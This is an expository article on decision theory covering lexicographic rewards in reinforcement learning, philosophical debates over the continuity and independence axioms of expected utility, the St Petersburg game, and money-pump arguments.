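In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state and of a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to maximise its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that a single number per step is enough to express any goal.

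Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, examine this hypothesis without continuity. They treat an outcome as a sequence of events rather than rewards, and derive the rewards from preferences over lotteries of such sequences. They assume completeness, transitivity, two-way independence and an axiom called Memorylessness. Under Memorylessness, after any event the agent must either rank all possible continuations as it would have ranked them without the event, or find them all equally good. In the second case, the event is terminal.

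Under these axioms, the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where u and the reward r(e) are lists of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically, and the matrix Γ(e) plays the role of a discount factor. The proof uses the uniqueness of the utilities. Since a non-terminal event leaves the ranking of continuations unchanged, the utilities with and without the event can differ only by a permitted change of scale.

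The theorem needs a further assumption to guarantee lists of finite length, because there are infinitely many sequences of events. For example, an agent that regards each additional repetition of some event as infinitely better than all the previous ones satisfies the axioms, but its preferences require infinitely many levels.

Two levels are enough if we add another axiom, Safety First. It requires that there be an outcome w such that any lottery with a chance of w is worse than every lottery with no chance of w. Shakerinava and colleagues assume the usual continuity axiom for lotteries without w. They then show that the agent must rank lotteries as Chipman's investor does, first by the chance of w and then by expected utility.

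Safety First covers only comparisons with a perfectly safe lottery, but independence extends it to other comparisons. Suppose one lottery avoids w with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. We can write each as a 10 percent chance of w and a 90 percent chance of some further lottery. For the first, this further lottery is perfectly safe. For the second, it has a one-in-three chance of w. Safety First implies that the safe one is better, and independence then implies that the first lottery as a whole is better than the second.

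Their main result for agents with a single unsafe outcome combines Safety First with Memorylessness. Each sequence has a safety value u₁, which is −1 if it ends in w and 0 otherwise, and a second value u₂ for ordinary rewards. When a non-terminal event e comes before τ, the values become

u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ) and u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ),

where r(e) and γ(e) are now ordinary numbers. If τ is a lottery of continuations, 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the agent stays safe. So if an event has reward 5 and the agent then faces a 10 percent chance of w, the reward contributes only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Rewards that the agent collects on the way to w count for nothing. The safety value has no discount factor, since a sequence that ends in w is as bad as w no matter how late w comes.

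In one of their examples, an agent has four steps to move between neighbouring states, and leaving certain states carries a 10 percent chance of w. From one starting state, the agent should go left and give up a high reward on the right, because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it should go right for the reward. To choose correctly, the agent must track both the chance of staying safe and the expected reward.

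Engineers often handle safety differently, by maximising reward subject to a limit on expected risk. Suppose the limit is 1 percent, and the agent can choose between a high reward with a 2 percent risk and a low reward with no risk. The best permitted policy is to toss a fair coin to choose between them. Such constraints violate independence as well as continuity, and the best policy may also depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic agents, like agents with ordinary rewards, always have a policy without randomisation that is optimal from every starting state.

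However, the proof assumes that every discount factor is below 1, and the safety value in their main result has a factor of exactly 1, so the theorem does not cover the case that motivated it. The assumption keeps total values bounded. Since the chance of w is bounded anyway, a similar result may well hold in that case, but they do not prove one.

If an agent's preferences satisfy Safety First, no single numerical reward can represent them in every environment. However large the penalty for w, some risk of w is small enough to be worth taking. In a fixed environment, a single reward may still be enough, as Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose the agent has finitely many policies to choose from, their chances of w differ by at least 0.001 whenever they differ at all, and their expected rewards before the penalty differ by at most 10. A penalty above 10,000 for w then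 ensures that the agent chooses a policy with the smallest available risk. But the same penalty may be too small in an environment with finer differences in risk, so whoever sets it has to know in advance which choices the agent will face.

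## Can it be rational to refuse every risk of the worst outcome?

Chipman's investor satisfies completeness, transitivity and two-way independence, so the investor's refusal to risk ruin is irrational only if rationality requires continuity. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. They usually take continuity to mean solvability, the condition that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The difference between solvability and the Archimedean axiom matters only for people who reject strict independence.

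### Trivial gains and disasters

In *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss an example that the philosopher Larry Temkin published in 2001. Someone earns more than a million dollars a year and could earn one dollar more, at some risk of ending up with no income. Temkin thinks that even a near-certain extra dollar isn't worth the slightest risk of losing everything. If he is right, continuity fails when A is the slightly higher income, B is the present income and C is an income of zero.

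Other examples have the same structure. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa used death as the worst outcome in their 1957 textbook. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson considers a social planner. Outcome B is a wonderful future for humanity, A is the same future with one extra minute of happy life for one person, and C is an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A planner who follows Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe would refuse every gamble between A and C. Stefánsson's "anti-continuity judgement" is the view that in some cases like these, no gamble between A and C is as good as B.

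This judgement is weaker than the view that some harms are incomparably bad. Someone might refuse to risk ruin for a dollar but accept a tiny risk of it for an enormous gain, whereas Chipman's investor accepts no risk of ruin, however large the gain.

### The risks people already take

Defenders of continuity often reply that nearly everyone accepts small risks of death for small benefits. People cross busy roads to look for a bargain, drive without a seat belt, or turn back for a £5 note they dropped in the street. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that if rationality requires continuity, then people who refuse such risks are irrational, and we can't show that they are by observing that other people accept them. Stefánsson adds that those who turn back for the note may not be thinking about the danger.

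Another reply is that continuity is a weak requirement, since an expected-utility maximiser who fears ruin enough accepts only a tiny risk of it. The online essay *VNM expected utility theory* calls continuity the theory's biggest shortcoming as a normative theory, but also says it is not very limiting. The philosopher Michael Resnik suggested that it may be reasonable to risk a large loss for a small gain if the chance of loss is, say, one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz grant this but point out that refusing may be reasonable too.

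Arrhenius and Rabinowicz take more seriously an objection they credit to Magnus Jiborn. Suppose someone receives a million offers of one dollar, each carrying a one-in-a-trillion risk of ruin. Refusing them all means giving up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a refusal can be reasonable as a single decision even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. This reply helps someone who would accept all million offers as a package but refuses any one of them alone. Chipman's investor would refuse the package too, so the investor's policy is consistent with each single decision, but the investor has to defend turning down a million dollars because of a one-in-a-million risk.

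### A chain of small steps

Temkin also described an argument that seems to show that people who reject continuity only in extreme cases must accept it in those cases too. The argument uses a long series of incomes, from over a million dollars down to zero, each one dollar lower than the one before. Continuity is hard to deny for three neighbouring incomes, since a large enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to make up for a small risk of losing one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this "continuity for easy cases". But if independence and transitivity hold, continuity for neighbouring outcomes implies continuity for the whole series.

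We can see how with four outcomes, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D. Suppose that

B ∼ 0.9A + 0.1C and C ∼ 0.9B + 0.1D.

By indifference independence, we can replace C in the first gamble with the second gamble. The 10 percent chance of C becomes a 9 percent chance of B and a 1 percent chance of D, so by transitivity

B ∼ 0.9A + 0.09B + 0.01D.

B now occurs on both sides. We can write the B on the left as 0.09B + 0.91B. On the right, the remaining 91 percent consists of A and D in the proportion 90 to 1, which is the gamble 0.989A + 0.011D, rounded to three places. If B were better or worse than this gamble, strict independence would make the two sides unequal after we mix each with the same 9 percent of B. So

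B ∼ 0.989A + 0.011D.

We have cancelled B, and this is the step that uses strict independence.

In terms of utility, the step from B to C is nine times as large as the step from A to B, and the step from C to D is nine times as large again. If the series continues in this way, the risk that someone at B would accept for the sake of A shrinks quickly but never reaches zero:

| Steps from B down to the bad outcome | Risk of it at which the gamble matches B |
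|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | about 1 in 3.9 billion |

Temkin's own version of the argument was flawed because he assumed from the start that each lottery's value is its expected utility on a scale of real numbers. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that this assumption already implies continuity in every case, without any chain of small steps, because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. For example, 7 lies five eighths of the way from 2 to 10, so an outcome with utility 7 is as good as a gamble with a 5/8 chance of 10 and a 3/8 chance of 2.

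Their repaired proof makes the replacements without cancelling anything. With a fifth outcome, E, and the same weights at each link, it shows that B is as good as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of A, 9 percent of B, 0.9 percent of C and 0.1 percent of E. This does not establish continuity, which concerns gambles between A and E alone. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find the result just as counterintuitive, because the gamble carries a risk of disaster and offers at best a slight improvement. K. K. Jensen proved a stronger result in 2012.

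Cancelling makes a great difference when the series is long. Suppose each dollar matters equally, so that every income is as good as an even chance of the incomes one dollar above and below it. If someone with an income of one million dollars makes the replacements all the way down to zero without cancelling, their chance of ending up with nothing is ½ to the power of one million, which has about 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. If they cancel at each link, the result is that they would accept about a one-in-a-million risk of ending up with nothing for one extra dollar.

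### Giving up one of the premises

Someone who accepts the whole argument must give up the anti-continuity judgement and agree that a trivial gain can be worth a risk of disaster if the risk is small enough. Everyone else must reject a premise. Temkin had criticised transitivity for years and gave his readers the impression that it was the premise at fault, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz regard giving up transitivity as a desperate measure.

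One could instead deny that small steps can lead from a good outcome to a disaster. On a lexicographic ranking, some step must be infinitely larger than the others, so it is not small, even if it looks small in dollars. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that any such step exists in the series of incomes. They also object that lexicographic rankings rule out trade-offs altogether. Limiting the first criterion to a sharp distinction, such as life or death, would prevent tiny differences on it between outcomes, but the chance of death would still vary continuously between lotteries, and the slightest difference in it would outweigh everything else.

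One could also reject indifference independence. Temkin thought the principle was almost a matter of logic, like substituting equals for equals in a formula. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that it is a substantive claim about the value of lotteries, and they give an example in the style of the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone who values safety might find $1,000 for certain exactly as good as a 90 percent chance of $3,000. If they have only a one-half chance of receiving whichever option they choose, and otherwise get nothing, neither option is safe, so they may prefer the resulting 45 percent chance of $3,000 to the 50 percent chance of $1,000.

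The example depends on the large difference between $3,000 and nothing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a second version of their proof, which replaces each outcome only with a gamble between its neighbours, where the differences are small. Reasons like Allais's do not directly apply to these replacements.

They also derive the unwelcome conclusion without independence, by assuming that continuity holds for small differences between lotteries as well as between outcomes. Suppose C is as good as some gamble between B and D. Since C is only slightly worse than B, so is this gamble. B must then be as good as some mixture of A and the gamble, and this mixture carries a risk of D. Repeating the argument from the bottom of the series introduces a risk of the worst outcome. The argument never replaces a prize inside a lottery with an equally good one, so rejecting independence does not avoid the conclusion.

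Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore reject continuity for easy cases. They argue that somewhere in Temkin's series, a satisfactory income is followed by one that is not satisfactory. Suppose the line falls just below $30,000. Someone who has $30,000 might refuse to risk getting $29,999 for a chance at $30,001, because they are already certain of a satisfactory income. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne objects that it is irrational to give much importance to such a line when the outcomes on either side are nearly the same. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that people may reasonably care about whether their life is satisfactory, as well as how much better one life is than another.

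In practice the line is vague, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this explains why continuity for easy cases looks so plausible. We can never point to three neighbouring incomes for which it clearly fails. Similarly, we can never point to a grain of sand whose removal turns a heap into something else, but if we conclude that removing a grain never makes a difference, we have to call a single grain a heap. They think Temkin's chain is another instance of this paradox, the sorites.

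This solution is hard to accept for anyone who also accepts two-way independence. The person with $30,000 then regards losing one dollar as infinitely worse than gaining one dollar is good. If continuity holds among the higher incomes, gaining a million dollars is only finitely many times as good as gaining one. So this person, who refuses to take risks for trivial gains, would have to refuse them for any gain, even a near-certain extra million with a one-in-a-billion risk of falling to $29,999.

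### Stefánsson's argument without independence

Stefánsson rejects independence on other grounds, but he still finds the anti-continuity judgement difficult to hold. He considers people who, when no risk is involved, want as much as possible of some continuous quantity, such as lifetime income. He assumes continuity for neighbouring outcomes, the transitivity of "equally good", and a principle he calls downward trade-off. Under this principle, if we make the worse prize of a gamble slightly worse, we can always make up for it by raising the probability of the better prize while keeping it below 1.

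Stefánsson's argument reaches D from the same starting point as before. Let B be as good as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of A and a 10 percent chance of C. By downward trade-off, this gamble is as good as one between A and D with some higher chance q of A, so B is as good as that gamble too. Without independence we can't calculate that q is about 0.989, but we know it is less than 1. Repeating the step takes us down to the worst outcome in the series. This covers gambles in which the better prize is only one step above B. With an analogous principle for improving the better prize, he derives continuity for every triple of outcomes.

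He regards downward trade-off as an assumption about how finely graded the outcomes are, not as a requirement of rationality, and he thinks that someone who only wants more income could hardly deny it. But Chipman's investor does deny it when the worse prize changes from m to w. To this investor, any gamble with some chance of w is worse than the original, however high the chance of b. The principle is convincing when both prizes are ordinary incomes, but when the lower one is a catastrophe, it requires the investor to accept some risk of catastrophe where there was none before, which is very close to what the investor disputes.

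Stefánsson therefore looks for weaker conditions compatible with the anti-continuity judgement. He limits both downward trade-off and continuity for neighbouring outcomes to cases where the lower outcome is not catastrophic. Restricting only continuity would not be enough, because downward trade-off would still extend the chain to catastrophic outcomes. For catastrophes he proposes distance continuity, under which a gamble between a catastrophe and some better outcome can match the status quo if and only if the better outcome is far enough above the status quo.

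Stefánsson's example has ten outcomes, numbered from worst to best, and only outcome 1 is catastrophic. An outcome counts as far enough above another if it is at least seven places higher. Someone at outcome 3 then accepts some risk of catastrophe to reach outcome 10, but no risk at all to reach outcome 9. Stefánsson acknowledges that counting places may be a poor measure of distance, since the gaps between outcomes may differ in size. Some people would also reject the condition because they think no improvement justifies any risk of catastrophe, a view he finds too extreme.

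Someone who accepts distance continuity can refuse to risk the worst outcome for trivial gains and still risk it for larger ones, but only if they give up independence. Suppose that outcome 3 is as good as a 90 percent chance of outcome 10 with outcome 1 otherwise, and that outcome 4 is as good as a 10 percent chance of outcome 10 with outcome 3 otherwise. By independence, we can replace outcome 4 and cancel outcome 3 as before, which makes outcome 3 as good as a 98.9 percent chance of outcome 4 with outcome 1 otherwise. But distance continuity rules out any such gamble being as good as outcome 3, because outcome 4 is only one place above it. People who accept independence, and continuity among the outcomes that are not catastrophic, must therefore either accept some risk of catastrophe for every improvement or refuse any such risk for all improvements.

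### Unbounded utility and the St Petersburg game

So far every gamble has had finitely many outcomes. If a gamble has infinitely many, someone may refuse any chance of facing it, however small, even if they regard no single outcome as infinitely bad.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe a woman called Lin who values each extra dollar equally and maximises expected value in ordinary gambles. She considers the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. If the game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing when all of them were tails, its expected value would be

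½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n dollars.

The full game is better than each of these shortened versions, since it never pays less and sometimes pays more. So Lin values it above any finite sum.

Lin therefore violates the Archimedean axiom. The game is better for her than $1, and $1 is better than nothing, so the axiom requires some small enough chance of playing to be worse than $1. But a one-in-a-million chance of playing is better than a one-in-a-million chance of playing the version that stops after two million tosses, and that second chance is worth $2. The same argument works for any smaller chance if the shortened version allows more tosses.

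In the reversed game, the player loses $2, $4, $8 and so on. Lin would refuse any risk of having to play it, no matter how much she could gain, because the game as a whole is infinitely bad for her. Yet each possible loss is finite, and she would risk any one of them for a dollar if the chance were small enough.

We can construct such games for any utility function that lacks an upper or lower limit, by choosing prizes whose utilities grow or fall quickly enough. So if the axioms cover these gambles, utility must be bounded. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits the mathematician Karl Menger with first observing in 1934 that the paradox calls for bounded utility, and the economist Kenneth Arrow with a proof published in 1970. The paper says Arrow's theorem covers any utility function that satisfies the conditions of the expected utility theorem. That claim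 is too broad for the von Neumann–Morgenstern version, which can be limited to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Lin satisfies all its axioms for those lotteries.

A different kind of continuity can require bounded utility even for these finite lotteries. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) examines when utility changes continuously with the outcome, and notes that a natural condition for this makes utility bounded, which excludes standard functions such as the square root and logarithm of wealth. For example, suppose the utility of a prize is the square root of its value in dollars, and consider a 1/n chance of n² dollars. As n grows, the chance of winning anything approaches zero, so in one sense the lottery approaches getting nothing for certain, which has utility 0. But the lottery's expected utility is always (1/n) × n = 1.

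Someone who wants to keep the Archimedean axiom for infinite gambles must therefore give up unbounded utility. Robert Aumann argued that utilities should be bounded, and *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes his argument as very convincing. But Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, bounded utility sometimes implies that we should choose options that are better for no one and worse for some people.

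A case with two people illustrates the problem. Suppose that utility equals total well-being up to 10 and stays at 10 for higher totals. Under the first option, a coin toss decides whether both people get 10 or both get nothing. Its expected utility is 5, since a total of 20 counts only as 10. Under the second option, the coin toss decides which person gets 9, and the other gets nothing. Its expected utility is 9, so it ranks higher. Yet each person would prefer the first option, which gives them an even chance of 10 rather than of 9.

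Someone who keeps unbounded utility must instead limit the axioms to finite gambles or accept that the Archimedean axiom fails for infinite ones. Russell and Isaacs think Lin's preferences are also defective because they violate an extension of independence to cases with infinitely many possibilities. Under this condition, roughly, if one option is at least as good as another whichever possibility is realised, and better in some cases, it must be better overall. Suppose Lin can play either of two St Petersburg games with separate coins. If she learned what the first would pay, she would prefer the second, because the first would then be worth only a finite sum. This is true whatever the first would pay, so she should prefer the second game now. By the same reasoning, she should also prefer the first. Russell and Isaacs support their condition with arguments about sequences of choices that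 leave a person worse off, much like the usual arguments for independence.

Infinite utilities do not solve Lin's problem. Anything worth more to her than every finite sum is also worth more than the game, because the game always pays a finite sum. So no prize, even an infinitely valuable one, could be exactly as good as playing. Russell and Isaacs's condition does allow infinite utilities, however. Chipman's investor, for example, can satisfy it while treating ruin as infinitely bad, provided that the utility of wealth is bounded, because the chance of ruin and the expected utility of wealth are then both finite averages, even in gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

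## Do arguments from consistency and exploitation establish the axioms?

The theorem shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility, but it doesn't show that anyone should satisfy them. Defenders of the axioms often argue that people who violate them will defeat their own purposes, because in some sequence of choices they will pay for something they could have kept for free. Some writers on artificial intelligence use this argument to predict that a sufficiently advanced AI system would not waste resources in this way, and so would behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

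Philosophers call this a money-pump argument. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates it with an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. They would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less. For the same reason, they prefer the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the academic has the original offer back and is $60 poorer.

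An academic who knows what the dean will offer can avoid this by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. If they accepted the associate professorship, they would then pay to exchange it for the full one, which would only take them back to where they started. So they stop at the assistant professorship.

Gustafsson replies with a different sequence of offers. The dean first offers to end the negotiations for a small fee, leaving the academic with the full professorship. If they refuse, the dean offers the associate professorship, and if they refuse that too, the assistant one. They would accept the assistant professorship if it were offered, so they would accept the associate one before it, which they prefer to the assistant one. Since they prefer the full professorship to the associate one even after paying the fee, they pay it. They could have kept the full professorship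 for free by refusing every offer.

The academic violates transitivity. To test independence, we need a decision tree in which chance determines part of the path.

### A plan that the agent later wants to change

Let w be nothing, m be $1 million and b be $3 million. Suppose someone prefers m for certain to an even chance of b or w, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a one-third chance of b to a two-thirds chance of m, with w otherwise in each case, because they may get nothing either way and b is the bigger prize. These preferences violate independence, because mixing both options in the first choice with the same one-third chance of w reverses the preference.

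Suppose an organiser rolls a die. If it lands on 1 or 2, the person gets nothing. Otherwise, they choose between $1 million and a coin toss for $3 million. Before the roll, planning to toss the coin gives them a one-third chance of $3 million, and planning to take the million gives them a two-thirds chance of $1 million. They prefer the first plan, but if the die lands on 3 or more, they will prefer to take the million.

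The organiser also offers, before the roll, to commit them to the coin toss for $100. We assume that they would rather pay $100 for a one-third chance of b than have a two-thirds chance of m for free. What they do depends on how they deal with the expected change of mind:

| | Before the roll | If the die lands on 3 or more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive agent | refuses the offer and plans to toss | takes the million | two-thirds chance of m |
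| Sophisticated agent | pays $100 | must toss the coin | one-third chance of b, less $100 |
| Resolute agent | refuses the offer and plans to toss | tosses the coin | one-third chance of b |

The naive agent picks the best plan without asking whether they will carry it out, and ends up with the lottery they like least of the three. The organiser could also take the agent's money directly. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that pays $1 million if the die shows 3 or more. They would pay $100 before the roll to swap the $1 million for the coin toss, and another $100 to swap back if the die then showed 3 or more.

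The sophisticated agent uses backward induction. They foresee that they would take the million, so they pay to prevent it. But they could have had the same chance of b for free by refusing the offer and tossing the coin. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post by Ihor on the forum LessWrong, originally claimed that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that this is false on the usual definition, and Ihor added a note accepting the correction.

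Only the resolute agent loses nothing, but they must toss the coin at a point where they would take the million if that were the only choice they ever faced.

### Hammond's derivation of independence

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from two conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. The first, consistency in subtrees, is that at any point in a tree the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. The second, which Hammond called consequentialism, is that the lotteries the agent's choices lead to depend only on which lotteries are available, not on how the tree arranges them.

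The argument for independence compares two decision trees. In one, the agent chooses directly between αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r. In the other, chance moves first, giving the agent r with probability 1−α and otherwise a choice between p and q. The same two lotteries are available in both trees, so consequentialism requires the agent to find the same ones acceptable. Consistency in subtrees requires it to choose between p and q after the chance move as it would if they were the only options from the start. So p is acceptable in a choice between p and q if and only if the mixture with p is acceptable in a choice between the mixtures, which is two-way independence.

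Hammond also obtains a complete and transitive ranking, because the agent has to make a choice in every decision tree. The ranking describes the agent's behaviour, so it covers p and q even if the agent has no opinion about them.

Hammond had to add continuity as a separate assumption. Chipman's investor, who first minimises the chance of ruin, satisfies both of Hammond's other conditions. Because the investor's ranking satisfies two-way independence, the best choice after a chance move is always part of the best overall plan.

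### Gustafsson's premises

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) asks how much one must assume to defend each version of independence. The weakest version excludes only reversals: if p ≻ q, then αq + (1−α)r is not better than αp + (1−α)r, though the two mixtures may be equally good.

The argument against reversals uses the die game without the organiser's offer. Before the roll, the person prefers the plan to toss the coin, so they shouldn't follow the plan to take the million. But following the plan to toss means tossing the coin after a 3 or more, when they prefer the million. Whatever they do, they follow a plan when they prefer another that is available. The argument has two premises:

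- **Prospect Guidance:** A rational agent never follows a plan, now or at any later point they might reach, if they prefer the lottery that another available plan leads to.
- **Preferential Invulnerability:** Rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality, in any possible situation.

This argument doesn't apply directly to the best-known violations of independence, which come from Maurice Allais. His example has four gambles:

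| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Gamble 3 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Gamble 4 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Suppose someone prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. We can turn the first pair into the second by replacing a shared 89 percent chance of $1 million with an 89 percent chance of nothing, so their preference depends on what the gambles in each pair have in common. Gustafsson adapts an argument by Howard Raiffa against such preferences. A coin toss decides which pair the person will choose from, and they must pay a small fee, say $1, for Gamble 1 or Gamble 4. If they still prefer those gambles with the fee, they will pay it whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, they then have a 50 percent chance of $1 million, a 5 percent chance of $5 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing, less $1 in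 every case. If they had planned to take Gambles 2 and 3 instead, they would have had the same chances without the fee.

This argument needs two further premises. Continuity of Strict Preference requires that if p ≻ q, then p is still better than q after we make every outcome of p worse by some small amount. The Weak Principle of Equiprobable Dominance requires that p is better than q if we can pair their outcomes at equal probabilities so that every outcome of p is better than its partner.

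Excluding reversals and Allais's preferences does not guarantee expected utility. Gustafsson shows this with a theory that divides outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling. A lottery's score is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or 0 if this is negative. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity and the Archimedean axiom, and has no reversals. But it violates independence. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, yet an even chance of good or cancelling is as good as an even chance of neutral or cancelling, since both score 0. The theory violates even weak independence. A neutral and a cancelling outcome both score 0, but an even chance of good or neutral scores 0.5, while an even chance of good or cancelling scores 0.

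To establish strict independence, Gustafsson also has to exclude cases where p ≻ q but their mixtures with r are equally good. He turns these cases into preference reversals. By Continuity of Strict Preference, some slightly worse version of p, call it p⁻, is still better than q. Under a stronger dominance principle, one lottery is better than another if every outcome is at least as good as its partner and one is better. So the mixture of p and r is better than the mixture of p⁻ and r. Since the mixture of q and r is as good as the mixture of p and r, it is also better than the mixture of p⁻ and r, even though p⁻ is better than q.

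The full argument therefore has six premises: Prospect Guidance, Preferential Invulnerability, Continuity of Strict Preference, the stronger dominance principle, completeness and transitivity. The same premises establish two-way independence. In 2020 Gustafsson doubted that such arguments could establish completeness. In 2022 *Money-Pump Arguments* offered one that does, though it needs several additional principles.

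As stated, Continuity of Strict Preference is incompatible with a worst outcome. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers b to w also prefers an even chance of b or w to getting w for certain. The premise then requires a version of the even chance in which every outcome is worse, but no outcome is worse than w. We can avoid this problem if we instead make a lottery worse by moving a small probability from its better outcomes to w.

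### Can anyone exploit the any-chance ranking?

On the any-chance ranking, only w for certain is bad. Gustafsson doesn't apply his argument to this ranking, so the application here is ours. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent b on heads and a choice between b and w on tails. Before the toss, the agent is indifferent between planning to take b after tails, which gives b for certain, and planning to take w, which gives an even chance of b or w. After tails it prefers b to w, so it takes b. It never has to abandon a plan it preferred or pay to change its mind.

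A sophisticated agent whose ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies weak independence cannot be money-pumped in any decision tree. A money pump would leave the agent with something worse than a lottery it could have had, but this agent always ends up with a lottery at least as good, by its own ranking, as any other the tree made available. We can prove this by backward induction. At the last choice, the agent takes a best option. At an earlier choice, it compares the lotteries its later choices lead to, each already at least as good as any other on its branch, and takes the best of these. At a chance node, we can replace the lottery on each branch with any alternative available there, one branch at a time, and by weak independence no replacement improves the whole.

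The agent with the any-chance ranking can still lose almost everything, because it is willing to trade between options it ranks equally. Suppose it starts with b for certain. It is willing to exchange b for a coin flip that gives b on heads and w on tails, because both options give it some chance of b. If the coin lands tails, it will exchange w for a one-in-a-million chance of b, which it prefers. By its own ranking it is then as well off as it was at the start, although it will almost certainly end up with w.

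An exploiter could not charge this agent a fee, because the agent doesn't care about fees. If it cared about losing a dollar, b with a dollar less would lie strictly between b and w. With such a middle level, weak independence and the Archimedean axiom imply expected utility, as we saw earlier.

Hammond's conditions still exclude the ranking. Before the toss, the agent finds both plans acceptable, but after tails it accepts only b. In a direct choice between b for certain and an even chance of b, it could choose either, so what it accepts depends on the structure of the tree.

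Strict stochastic dominance also excludes the ranking, without appealing to sequences of choices. A lottery p stochastically dominates q if, for every outcome x, p gives at least as high a chance as q of something at least as good as x, and for some x it gives a higher chance. The condition requires that p is then better than q. The any-chance ranking violates it because the agent finds b for certain and a 1 percent chance of b equally good, although the first dominates the second. The any-risk ranking violates it too, since it makes a 99 percent chance of b as bad as w.

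Adding strict stochastic dominance to weak independence and the Archimedean axiom is enough to give expected utility. If b ≻ w, dominance implies that a lottery with an even chance of b or w ranks strictly between them, which provides the middle level. A defender of expected utility can therefore appeal to dominance to reject these two rankings, without showing that someone who holds them could be exploited.

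### Why there is no money pump for continuity

*Money-Pump Arguments* claims to have compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and strict independence, but for continuity it offers only "almost a money-pump argument". The result about weak independence explains why a full money-pump argument for continuity is impossible. The result applies to Chipman's investor, who violates only continuity, so the investor never ends up with a lottery they consider worse than another they could have had.

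The investor would give up a million dollars to reduce the risk of ruin by one in a trillion, and would almost certainly get nothing for it. But they consider the exchange an improvement when they make it and have no reason to reverse it later. If this is a mistake, they have overvalued the reduction in risk, and we can't show that by pointing to another option that they themselves preferred.

### Is it rational to keep to the plan?

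Someone who rejects independence can accept Hammond's and Gustafsson's reasoning but reject a premise. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book. Resolute agents choose the best plan for the whole tree and carry it out, even where they would choose differently if they started again from that point, so they give up consistency in subtrees. *On The Independence Axiom* defends this position and points out that Hammond's conditions are sufficient for avoiding exploitation but not necessary, because agents can also avoid it by sticking to their plans.

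The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which this seems natural. A mother has one treat to give to either her daughter Abbie or her son Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly, because a toss is fairer. This violates independence, which implies that the toss is worse than giving the treat to Ben. Now suppose Abbie wins the toss. If only the remaining options matter, the mother should toss again, since she prefers a toss to giving Abbie the treat. The same would be true if Ben won, so she would never stop tossing. Machina's answer is that Ben has already had his chance, and this still matters after he has lost.

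The mathematician Scott Garrabrant describes a couple, Alice and Bob, who reason similarly. They must move to Atlanta, which Alice prefers, or Boston, which Bob prefers. If Bob gets a certain job, they will move to California instead, which he would like much better. We can illustrate the example with these utilities:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Boston | 6 | 3 | 18 |
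| California | 6 | 10 | 60 |

Garrabrant suggests ranking lotteries by a geometric average of people's expected utilities. For two people with equal weight, this gives the same ranking as multiplying their expected utilities. Under this rule, the couple choose Boston over Atlanta. But suppose Bob has an 80 percent chance of getting the job. Planning to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it gives Alice an expected utility of 6.6 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 54. Planning to move to Boston instead gives them 6 and 8.6, for a product of about 52. So the couple plan to move to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job, because he already has a good chance of getting what he wants.

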